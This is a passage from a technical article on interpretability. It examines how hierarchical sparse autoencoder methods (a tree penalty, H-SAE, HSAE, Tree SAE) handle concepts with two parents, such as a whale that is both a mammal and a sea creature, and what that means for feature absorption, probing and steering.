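People can also get rid of a crossing by changing what a word means, as happened with "fish". In The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that whales used to be fish. Ordinary speakers counted them as fish, and the later change in usage didn't correct a factual error. Laporte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, also rejects the standard story that scientists discovered that whales are not fish. When "fish" meant something like "creature of the sea", it crossed with "mammal". Today it doesn't, so the two categories fit into a tree. People still group whales with tuna and sharks, but they now call them "sea creatures".

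### Are the second parents only roles?

Someone could accept all these overlaps and still defend the tree by denying that "sea creature" is a kind. On this view, a whale is a kind of mammal, and calling it a sea creature describes where it lives. In 1983, the computer scientist Ronald Brachman pointed out that people who built networks of concepts were using a single "is-a" link for several different relations. If those relations get separate links, the argument goes, the kinds will form a tree and the apparent second parents will turn out to be habitats, roles or uses.

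OntoClean, Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty's method for checking taxonomies, distinguishes properties a thing can lose and still exist, such as being a student, from properties it can't, such as being a mammal. If every member of a category could leave it, OntoClean forbids placing under it any category whose members can't leave. An orca in a concrete tank no longer lives in the sea but is still an orca, so by this rule "orca" belongs under "mammal" and not under "lives in the sea".

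This is a serious objection, and acting on it has practical benefits. Koeva and Hristov wanted every noun in WordNet to inherit its properties along one unambiguous path, so that software could work out, for example, which nouns can be the subject of "cook". They went through all 1,421 synsets with several parents and proposed a single true parent for each. They recommended deleting only 66 links. They changed another 112 to part-whole or member-group relations, where the original "is-a" link was presumably a mistake. They kept 1,200 but relabelled them, using labels such as "form", "function" or "characteristic". In their scheme, hydrogen is an element with the form of a gas, and silicon is an element with the function of a semiconductor.

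Koeva and Hristov assumed that each synset has only one true parent, so their result can't count as evidence that it does. It also isn't always obvious which parent that would be. WordNet puts "potato" under starches, root vegetables and vegetables of the nightshade family, and they chose the nightshade family as its true parent.

Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, gave 1,339 of these decisions to four small language models. The models matched the manual choice between 45% and 54% of the time. Nearly all the synsets had two candidates, so guessing would have done about as well. But any two models agreed with each other on 53% to 78% of the choices, so they weren't guessing. Given one worked example, all four agreed on 48% of the synsets and matched the manual choice on slightly more than half of those. Much stronger models exist now and might do better.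 However, nobody had checked the manual choices against a second person's judgement, so some of the disagreement could come from problems in the manual data.

The Gene Ontology is a harder case for the objection. Its editors already use separate links for "is a", "part of" and "occurs in", as Brachman asked. "Hexose biosynthetic process" still has two parents, and both are broader types of the same process rather than roles or habitats. A defender of trees could split the term into a substance and a process and give each its own tree, but would then have to give up the single tree.

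For feature dictionaries, a more basic problem with the objection is that new labels don't change which things fall under which categories. Koeva and Hristov found that their new "form" link passed the usual test for a parent, because if something is hydrogen, then it is a gas. Likewise, "sea creature" still crosses with "mammal" even if someone calls it a habitat.

A dictionary of features has to represent roles and habitats as well as kinds. If a network's activations encode that an animal lives in the sea, some atom has to represent that, or the reconstruction will be wrong. The sparsity penalty depends only on which atoms are active and how strongly, so it is the same whether a researcher calls the link between "whale" and "sea creature" a kind, a role or a habitat.

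The distinction between kinds and roles affects how strict a method should be. Every whale is a mammal, but a few whales live in tanks, and hydrogen becomes a liquid if it is cold enough. If the whale atom can fire only when the sea-creature atom also fires, the method will be wrong about a whale in an aquarium. The broader feature can still be absorbed despite these exceptions, since absorption also occurred without strict implication in synthetic tests by Chanin and colleagues.

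## What a single-tree prior assumes

Some methods with a built-in hierarchy prevent a child atom, such as whale, from firing without its parent, mammal, while others only discourage it. They also differ in where they impose the single-parent constraint. The oldest version puts the tree into the sparsity penalty, and it shows both how a tree counters absorption and why a second parent causes problems.

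### A penalty on whole subtrees

In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) arranged the atoms of a dictionary in a tree. They wanted an atom to be active in a code only if all its ancestors were, so that if an atom is inactive, all its descendants are too. To build this into the penalty, they gave each atom a group containing the atom and all its descendants. If "animal" sits above "dog" and "cat", the dog and cat groups contain one atom each, and the animal group contains all three.

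The simplest penalty of this kind counts the groups that have at least one active atom. An active dog atom already activates two groups, its own and the animal group, so activating the animal atom as well adds nothing to the penalty. If the penalty counted atoms instead, activating the animal atom would add one, and that increase encourages absorption.

A count is hard to minimize, so the researchers used a convex substitute that Zhao and colleagues had introduced in 2009:

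Ω(f) = w₁‖f[G₁]‖ + w₂‖f[G₂]‖ + … + wₘ‖f[Gₘ]‖

Here Gⱼ is the group of atom j, f[Gⱼ] is the list of strengths in that group, and wⱼ is a positive weight. The bars denote either the Euclidean length of the list or its largest absolute value.

The algorithm alternates two steps. A gradient step on the reconstruction error produces provisional strengths u. A proximal step then replaces u with the code f that minimizes

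½‖u − f‖² + λΩ(f)

For a single group G with weight w, using Euclidean length, the solution is

f[G] = max(0, 1 − λw/‖u[G]‖) · u[G]

If the group's length is λw or less, every strength in it drops to zero. The group contains an atom and everything below it, so this zeroes the whole subtree. If the length is greater than λw, all the strengths shrink by the same factor, so the top atom's strength stays nonzero unless it was already zero.

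The next table works through an example in which λw is 1 for every group.

| | Animal | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional strengths | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Result with a plain L1 penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tree penalty, after the dog and cat groups | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tree penalty, after the animal group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 lowers each strength by 1, stopping at zero, which leaves the dog atom active and the animal atom at zero. The tree penalty first does the same to the dog and cat strengths. The animal group then has length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, which is exactly the threshold, so all three strengths become zero. With stronger evidence of 3 for animal, 5 for dog and 0.5 for cat, the tree penalty gives 2.4, 3.2 and 0, so the animal and dog atoms are both active.

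Strengths in an SAE can't be negative, and Jenatton and colleagues warn that this restriction can break the rule. If the provisional strength for animal is −0.5, the restriction sets it to zero first. A provisional strength of 5 for dog then ends up at 3, while its parent, animal, stays at zero.

The tree penalty also changes how absorption affects the total penalty. In the earlier example, a dog produces the activation u + v, and full absorption replaces the atoms for u and v with a single dog atom along u + v. The figures below are the penalties for one dog, with all weights equal to 1 and all atoms of unit length.

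| Penalty | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Tree penalty, Euclidean length | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| Tree penalty, largest value | 2 | 2.83 |

The fully absorbed dog atom has to fire at √2, and the tree penalty counts this activation twice, once in the dog group and once in the animal group, so full absorption no longer lowers the penalty. Partial absorption still does under the Euclidean version, which reaches its minimum of about 2.30 when the dog atom has absorbed roughly 30% of the animal direction. Under the largest-value version, any absorption raises the penalty.

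### Why nested groups are convenient

With many groups, the algorithm works from the leaves up to the root and visits each group once. Jenatton and colleagues proved that this single pass gives the exact solution if every pair of groups is either nested or disjoint, which is Alexander's definition of a tree applied to sets of atoms.

Suppose the mammal group lies inside the animal group. The correct reduction for the mammal group depends on the ratios between the strengths in it. When the algorithm later shrinks the animal group, it multiplies every strength in the mammal group by the same factor. The ratios don't change, so the earlier reduction is still correct.

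This stops working if "whale" sits under both "mammal" and "sea creature", because the whale atom is then in both groups and neither group contains the other. Suppose the provisional strengths are 3 for mammal, 3 for sea creature and 5 for whale, and every threshold is again 1. The whale group's step lowers whale to 4. The mammal group's step then lowers mammal to 2.4 and whale to 3.2, and the sea-creature group's step lowers sea creature to 2.32 and whale to 2.47. But mammal and sea creature started equal and have the same role, so the exact solution must give them equal strengths. The last step shrank whale without shrinking mammal, which changed the ratio between them that the mammal step had used.

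The penalty still makes sense when groups overlap without nesting, but minimizing it takes more work. Allowing only one parent is therefore partly a computational choice. For a tree, the pass takes time at most proportional to the number of atoms times the depth of the tree, and with Euclidean length the time grows only with the number of atoms. An image of 262,144 pixels took about 0.013 seconds on one processor core.

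Jenatton and colleagues first tested the penalty on wavelets, where the tree was already known. Wavelets describe an image at several scales, and each coarse wavelet has finer ones beneath it that cover parts of the same area. The researchers added noise to 12 standard images and tried to remove it. With one type of wavelet at a medium noise level, image quality averaged 26.41 decibels with the tree penalty and 25.30 with L1. Each extra decibel means about 20% less squared error.

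With learned atoms, nobody knows the right tree beforehand. Jenatton and colleagues fixed the tree's shape and learned the atoms within it, expecting them to "self-organize" to match. They present this as an advantage, and it did improve the reconstruction of small image patches. But a sensible-looking tree, here or in an SAE, is weak evidence that the data has that shape, because the atoms could also have adapted to a different tree.

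### H-SAE: a private dictionary for each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, moved the tree from the penalty into the network. They started from a finding by Park and colleagues (2024) that language models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their model, H-SAE, processes an activation x as follows:

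1. A standard encoder computes the strengths of a set of general atoms and keeps the 32 largest.
2. Each general atom that remains active projects x into its own small subspace, of four or eight dimensions.
3. A small SAE within that subspace, with 16 or 64 atoms, keeps only its strongest atom.
4. The model projects the result back and adds it to the general atom's contribution.

In symbols, the reconstruction is the sum, over the active general atoms j, of

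zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ · SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)

where zⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of the general atom, and Vⱼ and Uⱼ are learned matrices that map into and out of its subspace. The loss also includes 0.1 times the error of the general atoms alone, so that they carry meaning of their own and don't serve only as switches.

The subscript in SAEⱼ identifies the single parent, general atom j. The small atoms exist only in atom j's dictionary, so no other general atom can use them. The model runs SAEⱼ only when atom j fires, so the small atoms can't fire without it.

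Letting only one small atom per dictionary activate also assumes that siblings exclude each other. This suits dog breeds, but if the dictionary under "dog" had one atom for corgis and another for puppies, a corgi puppy could activate only one of them.

On Gemma-2-2B, H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE. A version with 64 small atoms per general atom matched a standard SAE that needed four times the compute. The comparison favours H-SAE in one respect, because its codes can have up to 64 active atoms (32 general and 32 small), while the standard SAE had 32.

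H-SAE also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. An English passage and its French translation shared about 3.8 of the eight with H-SAE and 3.1 with the standard SAE. H-SAE did better for every pair of languages, though more than half the features still differed between English and French.

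The small atoms are often recognizable, but they aren't always subtypes of their parent. One general atom responds to marriage and has small atoms for engagement and divorce. Another responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a small atom for Stanford. Stanford isn't a type of Bay Area, but a mention of it may well imply the Bay Area as a topic, which is enough for the activation rule.

### HSAE: a parent as the sum of its children

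*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) ties children to parents much more loosely. Its HSAE is a different design from H-SAE, despite the similar name. It consists of four SAEs trained together on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 atoms, and links atoms to parents in the next smaller dictionary. Each SAE has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so a parent and its child belong to a coarser and a finer description of the same input, whereas H-SAE adds the two together.

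The links affect training in two ways. For every parent with children, the loss includes

‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

where a contribution is an atom's strength times its direction. This term has a weight of only 0.01. The model also swaps parents for children at random, at a rate of 5%, and uses the children's summed contributions in the parent's place.

HSAE reassigns the links every 5,000 steps. Each atom's parent becomes the atom in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder direction, except that the 20% of atoms with the weakest matches get no parent.

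Each atom has a single parent because only its best match is kept. A whale atom about equally similar to "mammal" and "sea creature" would go to whichever was slightly closer, and it could switch at the next update. Luo and colleagues require that no two parents share a child. The swapping gives them a reason for this, because if both parents had the whale atom as a child and the model swapped both, the whale's contribution would enter the reconstruction twice.

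Parents and children can rarely match exactly. If a parent points along u and its only active child along u + v, they differ by v, the part that makes the child distinct. Forcing them to match would erase v. Luo and colleagues found that too large a weight on this term reduced the variance the model explained.

They compared HSAE with four SAEs trained separately. The table gives scores for absorption on Gemma-2-2B, where 1 would mean none.

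| Atoms in the dictionary | HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

At the largest size, HSAE halved the measured absorption, from 15.6% to 7.8%. Variance explained was almost the same, at 71.0% and 71.2%. Other tests gave mixed results. At that size, HSAE was better at using a few atoms to detect concepts (0.873 against 0.855) and worse at removing spurious correlations (0.324 against 0.338).

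Without the extra loss and the swapping, HSAE would be four separate SAEs, so the improvement comes from the links. It's less clear how the links produce it. The extra loss depends only on the sum of the children's contributions, which absorption between two siblings leaves unchanged, so the loss directly penalizes absorption only when the two atoms don't share a parent. Luo and colleagues hadn't set out to reduce absorption, and they point out that Matryoshka SAEs, which assign no parents, show a similar benefit. A coarse-to-fine ordering may be enough without a tree.

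The links do make parents and children more consistent. Luo and colleagues measured this by predicting that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, then counting the errors.

| Version | Errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| Without random swapping | about 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| A parent for every atom | 24.0 |
| Links frozen early in training | 24.2 |
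| Without the extra loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

The extra loss accounts for most of the improvement. The result of giving every atom a parent suggests that some features don't belong in the tree. Part of that difference is automatic, though, because atoms without a parent can't cause wrong predictions.

Even so, children often fire without their parents. Averaged over the links in Gemma-2-2B's thirteenth layer, the parent was active 76.9% of the time when its child was, compared with 66.2% for the separate SAEs. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 34.7% and 30.9%. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches are a fault of the method or show that some activations aren't hierarchical.

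### Tree SAE: a switch with one parent

Tree SAE allows no such exceptions. Cao and colleagues divide one dictionary into two or four layers, and each atom can have only one parent because it stores a single index, which points to an atom in an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the model sets the atom's strength to zero. Otherwise the atom keeps its own strength. The atoms at the top have an imaginary root as their parent, which never switches them off.

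This switch would be easy to satisfy by itself, because an atom that fires on nearly every input could be a parent to any other atom, however unrelated. Tree SAE therefore also measures the reconstruction error at every layer, using only the atoms down to that layer, and adds up the errors. Matryoshka SAEs do the same with their nested dictionaries.

Cao and colleagues analysed why this helps, using one parent atom, one child atom and a concept that the two reconstruct together. Let p and c be the cosine similarities of the parent and the child to the concept. If the two atoms are perpendicular and reconstruct the concept perfectly, then p² + c² = 1. In that case the ordinary loss is zero whatever each atom contributes, even if the parent contributes nothing (p = 0). Including the error of the parent's layer makes the loss 1 − p², which is highest when p = 0.

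Tree SAE also chooses parents differently from HSAE, where an atom's direction determines its parent. Tree SAE moves only dead atoms, usually defined as those that haven't fired in the last 10 million tokens. It moves them to parents with a high accumulated training loss, either because those parents fire often or because they reconstruct poorly. An atom that does fire keeps its parent and learns whatever is useful under it, so the parent restricts what the atom can learn.

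The main tests used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and dictionaries of about 24,600 atoms, with between 32 and 80 active at once. At this size, Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and its reconstruction was better than both. With about 6,000 atoms, it had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs.

To test the links, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents and took up to five children for each. They trained a probe for each child's concept and checked whether the parent and child were both among the five atoms that best matched the probe's direction. Tree SAE passed substantially more often than the other SAEs. This was also true when they ignored the stored links and looked for pairs with correlated activity instead. But the test only checks whether a proposed parent is suitable, so a concept with a missing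 second parent could still pass.

Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that siblings represent different things. But low overlap would be likely anyway, because so few atoms are active at once. In the sparsest four-layer model, only 2 of the 10,752 atoms in the last layer are active on any given input.

The main drawback of the strict switch is dead atoms, since a child under a rarely active parent has few chances to learn. In one four-layer model, reallocation cut the share of dead atoms in the third layer from 8% to close to zero. Halfway through training, the method also moves any atoms still dead to the root, where they can fire freely. Cao and colleagues still report more dead atoms than in other SAEs. They blame the rigid structure and suggest a softer switch.

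### What a tree forbids and what it leaves out

| Method | What fixes the single parent | Can a child fire without it? | Can siblings fire together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree penalty | Groups of atoms must be nested or disjoint | Only if strengths can't be negative | Yes |
| H-SAE | Each small dictionary belongs to one general atom | No | No |
| HSAE | Each atom links only to its closest match | Yes | Yes |
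| Tree SAE | Each atom stores one parent index | No | Yes |

The difference between a hard rule and a soft preference matters most when a link has exceptions, such as the whale in an aquarium. If the whale atom is under "sea creature", H-SAE and Tree SAE can either wrongly activate the parent or leave the whale atom inactive. HSAE can activate the whale atom alone and incur a small penalty.

However, the hard rules allow soft absorption, because a parent that is barely active satisfies them. HSAE's extra loss compares the sizes of the contributions, so it penalizes such a parent.

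A missing link restricts the atoms much less than either kind of rule. Suppose "whale" is under "mammal" in one tree and "sea creature" heads another. The sea-creature atom can still fire on whales, because a tree prior restricts an atom only through its ancestors and descendants. The groups in the tree penalty are sets of atoms rather than inputs, so two groups can have no atoms in common even when their top atoms fire on overlapping inputs.

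H-SAE is the exception, because it lets only one small atom per dictionary fire at a time. If "mammal" and "sea creature" were both small atoms under "animal", they could never fire together, so H-SAE would have to leave one out for every whale.

The other methods all allow the correct code for a whale, with the mammal, sea-creature and whale atoms all active. But a forest can place the whale atom under only one of its two parents, here the mammal atom. Once the whale atom is active, activating the mammal atom adds nothing to the count of groups, while activating the sea-creature atom, which is in the other tree, adds one.

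## What a tree does to a concept with two parents

Suppose a tree lists "whale" under "mammal". Absorption changes how strongly atoms fire as well as how many do, so counting groups isn't enough to tell whether it lowers the penalty. The count alone suggests that on whales the mammal atom is safe from absorption and the sea-creature atom isn't. The worked example below, an illustration rather than a published result, compares the full penalties for a single whale.

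Suppose a network represents "mammal" as a direction m, "sea creature" as s, and whatever is special to whales as w. The three directions are perpendicular and have length one. A whale produces the activation

m + s + c·w

where c sets how strong the whale-specific part is compared with the parents. All atoms have length one, and every code in the example rebuilds the whale exactly, so the codes differ only in their penalty.

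### The whale without a tree

The unabsorbed code uses one atom for each direction. In sea absorption, the whale atom points along s + c·w and the sea-creature atom is inactive. In mammal absorption, the whale atom points along m + c·w and the mammal atom is inactive.

| Code | Strengths of mammal, sea creature, whale | L1 cost | Cost at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | 1, 1, c | 2 + c | 3 |
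| Sea-absorbed | 1, 0, √(1 + c²) | 1 + √(1 + c²) | 2.41 |
| Mammal-absorbed | 0, 1, √(1 + c²) | 1 + √(1 + c²) | 2.41 |

Both kinds of absorption lower the L1 penalty at every positive c, because √(1 + c²), the long side of a right triangle with short sides 1 and c, is always less than 1 + c. A whale atom that absorbed both parents would lower it further, to √(2 + c²), or 1.73 at c = 1. A plain L1 penalty therefore puts both parents at equal risk of absorption.

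### The whale under "mammal"

If the whale atom is below the mammal atom and the sea-creature atom is in a tree of its own, the penalty of Jenatton and colleagues has three groups: mammal with whale, whale alone, and sea creature alone. The penalties below use Euclidean length and give every group a weight of 1.

| Code | Mammal group | Whale group | Sea-creature group | Total at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
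| Unabsorbed | √(1 + c²) | c | 1 | 3.41 |
| Sea-absorbed | √(2 + c²) | √(1 + c²) | 0 | 3.15 |
| Mammal-absorbed | √(1 + c²) | √(1 + c²) | 1 | 3.83 |

Full mammal absorption has a higher sparsity penalty than the unabsorbed code. The difference is √(1 + c²) − c, which is positive for every c.

Sea absorption gives a lower penalty when √(2 + c²) is less than 1 + c. Squaring both sides gives 2 + c² < 1 + 2c + c², which means c > 1/2. Only whales affect the comparison, because other mammals and other sea creatures have the same penalty with either dictionary.

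The tree protects a concept's parent from absorption only if it lists that parent. With the whale atom under "mammal", absorbing "sea creature" still gives a saving, although at c = 1 the saving falls from 0.59 to 0.27 because the stronger whale atom now counts in two groups. Moving the whale atom under "sea creature" would allow the mammal atom to be absorbed instead.

Partial absorption, which also lowered the tree penalty in the dog example, weakens this contrast but doesn't remove it. If the whale atom can absorb any fraction of each parent's direction, the penalty at c = 1 is lowest, at about 2.99, when it absorbs 32% of the mammal direction and 66% of the sea-creature direction. On a whale, the mammal atom then fires at 0.68 and the sea-creature atom at 0.34.

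Partial absorption also has no threshold for c. Moving a small share t of the sea direction into the whale atom weakens the sea-creature atom by t but strengthens the whale atom by only about t²/2c, so a small enough t always lowers the penalty.

Bussmann and colleagues came across a concept with two parents in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 atoms, one atom fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 atoms, the corresponding atom no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily atom fired instead. "Lily" is both a female word and a name, and neither category contains the other, since "she" isn't a name and "Tom" isn't female. These SAEs had no tree, but a tree with "Lily" under "name" would do little to make the female-word atom fire on "Lily" again.

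### What the result depends on

The threshold of 1/2 applies to the Euclidean version of the penalty. If each group instead contributes its largest strength, full sea absorption lowers the penalty at every positive c. At c = 1, the penalty falls from 3 to 2.83 with full sea absorption and rises to 3.83 with mammal absorption.

At c = 1, full sea absorption is no longer beneficial if the sea-creature group has a weight below about 0.73 or the whale group has a weight above about 1.65. Jenatton and colleagues allow any positive weights, so someone could choose weights that prevent full absorption. But choosing them requires knowing c, which differs between concepts, and knowing that "whale" has a second parent.

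The angle between s and w affects these three codes, but the angle between m and s does not. If the whale-specific direction w points partly towards the sea direction s, combining the two produces a longer vector, which increases the penalty. At c = 1, full sea absorption is no longer beneficial once the cosine similarity of s and w exceeds about 0.22.

The parents may also differ in strength. Suppose c = 1 and the mammal direction has strength 1. Full sea absorption is then beneficial when the sea direction's strength is below about 1.6, so weak second parents are easy to absorb.

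A parent's strength can also vary between inputs, which a fixed whale atom can't reproduce. Chanin and colleagues tested this with one parent and one child, letting the parent's strength vary around 1. The parent's atom fired only faintly alongside the child's, at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1 and 0.12 when it was 0.9, and it didn't fire at all when the strength was 0.75.

Tree SAE and H-SAE limit how many atoms can be active instead of using a group penalty, but the same asymmetry appears. With "whale" under "mammal", silencing the mammal atom would also silence the whale atom, so absorbing "mammal" into the whale atom frees no place in the code. Absorbing "sea" does free a place, which another atom can use to reduce the error.

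However, Tree SAE has a second defence, because its loss also includes the reconstruction error of its earlier layers alone. Suppose the mammal and sea-creature atoms are in an earlier layer than the whale atom. Any share t of the sea direction that moves into the whale atom is missing from the earlier layer, which adds t² to the loss. Adding this error to the tree penalty, with λ = 0.1 and c = 1, cuts the best share of the sea direction from 66% to about 5%, and the best share of the mammal direction from 32% to about 3%.

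This defence covers both parents, whether or not the tree lists them. Matryoshka SAEs have it without a tree. H-SAE's defence is weaker because it gives the corresponding error a weight of only 0.1. The whale example therefore shows what the links contribute, and a method that combines them with nested reconstruction can do better than the links alone.

### Copies, false parents and missing parents

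Instead of absorption, a method could give each parent its own whale atom. H-SAE allows this because every general atom has a private dictionary. On a whale, the mammal and sea-creature atoms are both active, so both copies can fire and divide c between them. Every division rebuilds the whale equally well and has the same L1 penalty, so nothing determines how much each copy contributes.

Muchane and colleagues penalized overlap between general atoms to discourage duplicates, such as several atoms for "dog". This penalty doesn't apply to the small atoms, where the copies of "whale" would be. The tree penalty of Jenatton and colleagues even favors copying to some extent. At c = 1, the total penalty is 3.24 with two whale atoms at half strength and 3.41 with a single one. Sea absorption has a still lower penalty of 3.15, so copying doesn't prevent it.

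Duplicates also occur without a tree. Muchane and colleagues note that SAEs learn separate atoms for a French full stop and an English one, although the language model shares features between languages. Language and punctuation are crossing categories, so a French full stop has two parents. H-SAE's features overlap more between translations, which suggests that a tree doesn't have to make duplication worse. However, the comparison counted only the eight strongest features, so it would have missed copies outside them.

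Another option is to put one parent beneath the other. A chain from "mammal" to "sea creature" to "whale" is a valid tree that gives the whale atom both ancestors, but it also implies that every sea creature is a mammal, which is false for tuna. Under a strict switch, the sea-creature atom can fire on a tuna only if the mammal atom does. A mammal atom at strength 0.01 is enough and adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, so the mammal atom will probably fire faintly on every fish.

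Cao and colleagues describe a similar pair of atoms. In one Tree SAE, an atom for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever an atom for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. A test based only on joint activation would classify politics as a child of time. The time atom fired only weakly on the political words, and they concluded that the two concepts were unrelated. They don't attribute the weak activations to a missing parent, but a false parent would produce the same pattern.

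Finally, a method can leave the whale atom without a parent. Each of the three atoms is then in its own group in the tree penalty, so the penalty becomes plain L1 and no longer protects either parent.

HSAE leaves the 20% of atoms with the weakest matches unattached. Luo and colleagues describe these as independent features that don't fit a hierarchy, but some of them could have two parents. At c = 1, an atom along m + s + c·w has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each parent, while an atom along m + c·w has 0.71 with its only parent. HSAE compares encoder directions, which may not follow this pattern exactly. If they do, filtering out weak matches will tend to remove two-parent features first.

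### Eighteen atoms or ninety

The problem grows when whole classifications cross. Suppose we sort animals into ten groups by descent and eight by habitat, and every combination occurs. Without a tree, a dictionary needs 10 + 8 = 18 atoms, and each animal activates two of them.

A tree with descent at the top needs ten atoms for descent and eight for habitat below each of them, or 10 + 10 × 8 = 90 nodes. With habitat at the top, it needs 8 + 8 × 10 = 88. Adding a third classification of five diets brings the tree with descent at the top to 10 + 80 + 400 = 490 nodes, compared with 23 atoms without a tree.

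The 90 nodes include ten copies of "sea creature", one under each line of descent. If sea creatures are spread evenly over the ten lines of descent, each copy has only a tenth of the examples to learn from, which makes dead atoms more likely in Tree SAE.

A forest could avoid the copies by keeping descent and habitat in separate trees, as long as no atom stands for a combination such as "sea mammal". Such an atom would have two parents, but the forest would allow it only one.

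Sparsity alone also encourages combined atoms. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, where a single atom for "red triangle" replaces separate atoms for "red" and "triangle". In the animal example, 80 combined atoms would let each animal activate one atom instead of two. A tree with 90 nodes still activates two atoms per animal, so it makes the dictionary much larger without making the codes sparser.

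It can be hard to tell whether combined atoms are a mistake. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported composition on artificial data. One of its authors agreed with a commenter that the true features of the first dataset weren't the intended ones, so the SAE hadn't really learned composed features there. The count of 18 likewise assumes that the network represents descent and habitat separately.

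### Why HSAE can't simply share the whale

Dropping HSAE's rule against shared children, so that both parents could list the whale atom, would conflict with the way HSAE randomly swaps parents for the sum of their children.

Let v be the whale atom's contribution, and suppose that no other child of either parent is active. Without any replacement, the coarser dictionary reconstructs the whale as m + s. If both parents list the whale atom, replacing them has these effects:

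| Parents replaced | Reconstruction | Value of v that makes it exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | v + s | m + c·w |
| Sea creature | m + v | s + c·w |
| Both | 2v | half of m + s + c·w |

No value of v works in all three cases. If v is the complete whale, replacing both parents counts the whale twice. The squared error is then 2 + c², as large as if the model had reconstructed nothing.

At a replacement rate of 5%, both parents are replaced at once only 0.25% of the time, so double counting would be rare. The conflict between the first two rows would be far more common. HSAE's extra loss adds to this conflict at every step because it pulls v towards both m and s. That loss is smallest at v = (m + s)/2, which contains nothing specific to whales.

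Counting a shared child only once would fix the double replacement but not the conflict between the two single replacements. Giving each parent half of v has the same limitation. HSAE would need to split the whale's contribution into a part for each parent and a part of its own, which its simple sum over children can't do. With one parent, the problem doesn't arise because v = m + c·w makes the replacement exact.

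Shen and colleagues tested both HSAE and Tree SAE on synthetic data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only when all its parents were. Neither model recovered any of the eight pairs of parents, which was inevitable because neither can store two parents for one feature.

HSAE and Tree SAE both found the correct parent for only two of the eight single-parent features. HSAE's dictionary matched 23 of the 24 features and a plain SAE's matched all 24, but Tree SAE's matched only 10. The plain SAE may have avoided absorption because its limit on active atoms left room for the parents, so silencing them would have gained nothing. The test doesn't separate the effect of the two-parent features from other causes, such as Tree SAE's strict switch. Still, it shows that a model can learn good features without finding the right links,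 and that a tree can damage the features as well.

### Probing and steering "sea creature"

Researchers use a feature either to detect a concept (probing) or to change what the model does (steering). When steering, they can remove an atom's concept by setting the atom to zero, or insert the concept by adding the atom's direction. The distortions affect these uses differently.

| Distortion | Detecting sea creatures with the atom | Steering with the atom |
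|---|---|---|
| Whale atom absorbs the sea direction | Misses whales, or detects them only faintly | Adding it works; setting it to zero leaves the sea direction in whales |
| Each parent has a copy of the whale atom | Works | Works, but removing "whale" means finding both copies |
| "Sea creature" has a copy under each line of descent | One copy finds only sea mammals, or only sea birds | Setting one copy to zero leaves other sea creatures unchanged |
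| "Sea creature" sits under "mammal" | Works on tuna only if the mammal atom fires too | Switching off "mammal" also switches off "sea creature" |
| Whale atom has no parent | Misses whales, as may the mammal atom | Same as for the absorbed sea direction |

The first row is the most likely to mislead. If a tree lists whales, dolphins and seals under "mammal", it doesn't protect the sea-creature atom on those animals, but it does protect it on tuna if "tuna" is under "sea creature". The atom could then fail to activate on sea mammals in particular. A reader might conclude that the network doesn't represent whales as sea creatures, when the pattern came from the tree.

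Adding the atom still works because absorption changes when the atom fires, not its direction. In the synthetic tests by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's atom kept exactly the right direction even though it no longer fired on the child. Setting the parent's atom to zero on a whale does nothing, since it is already at zero. Setting the whale atom to zero removes the sea direction along with everything specific to whales.

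Shen and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B fit this pattern. They compared a plain SAE with their Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), which allows several parents and moves absorbed content back to them. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the atom that best detected words starting with that letter and tested its effect on new prompts. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Setting the atom to zero had an average effect of 3.91 with AG-SAE, 21% larger than the 3.23 with the plain SAE. Adding the atom had an effect of 4.79 with AG-SAE, 14% larger than the 4.22 with the plain SAE.

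Removal improved more than addition, as we'd expect if absorption was part of the problem. But going by the whale example, addition shouldn't have improved at all, so AG-SAE must also have changed something else. The comparison doesn't include a tree-based SAE, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from allowing second parents.

Splitting a concept into copies makes it harder to detect, even when each copy is easy to interpret. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one atom for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Letter and case are crossing classifications, and this SAE split the letter by case. A classifier that could use both atoms was noticeably better at detecting the letter than one limited to a single atom. Two copies are easy to combine, but to combine ten copies of "sea creature", someone first has to know that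 there are ten.

### When one parent is enough

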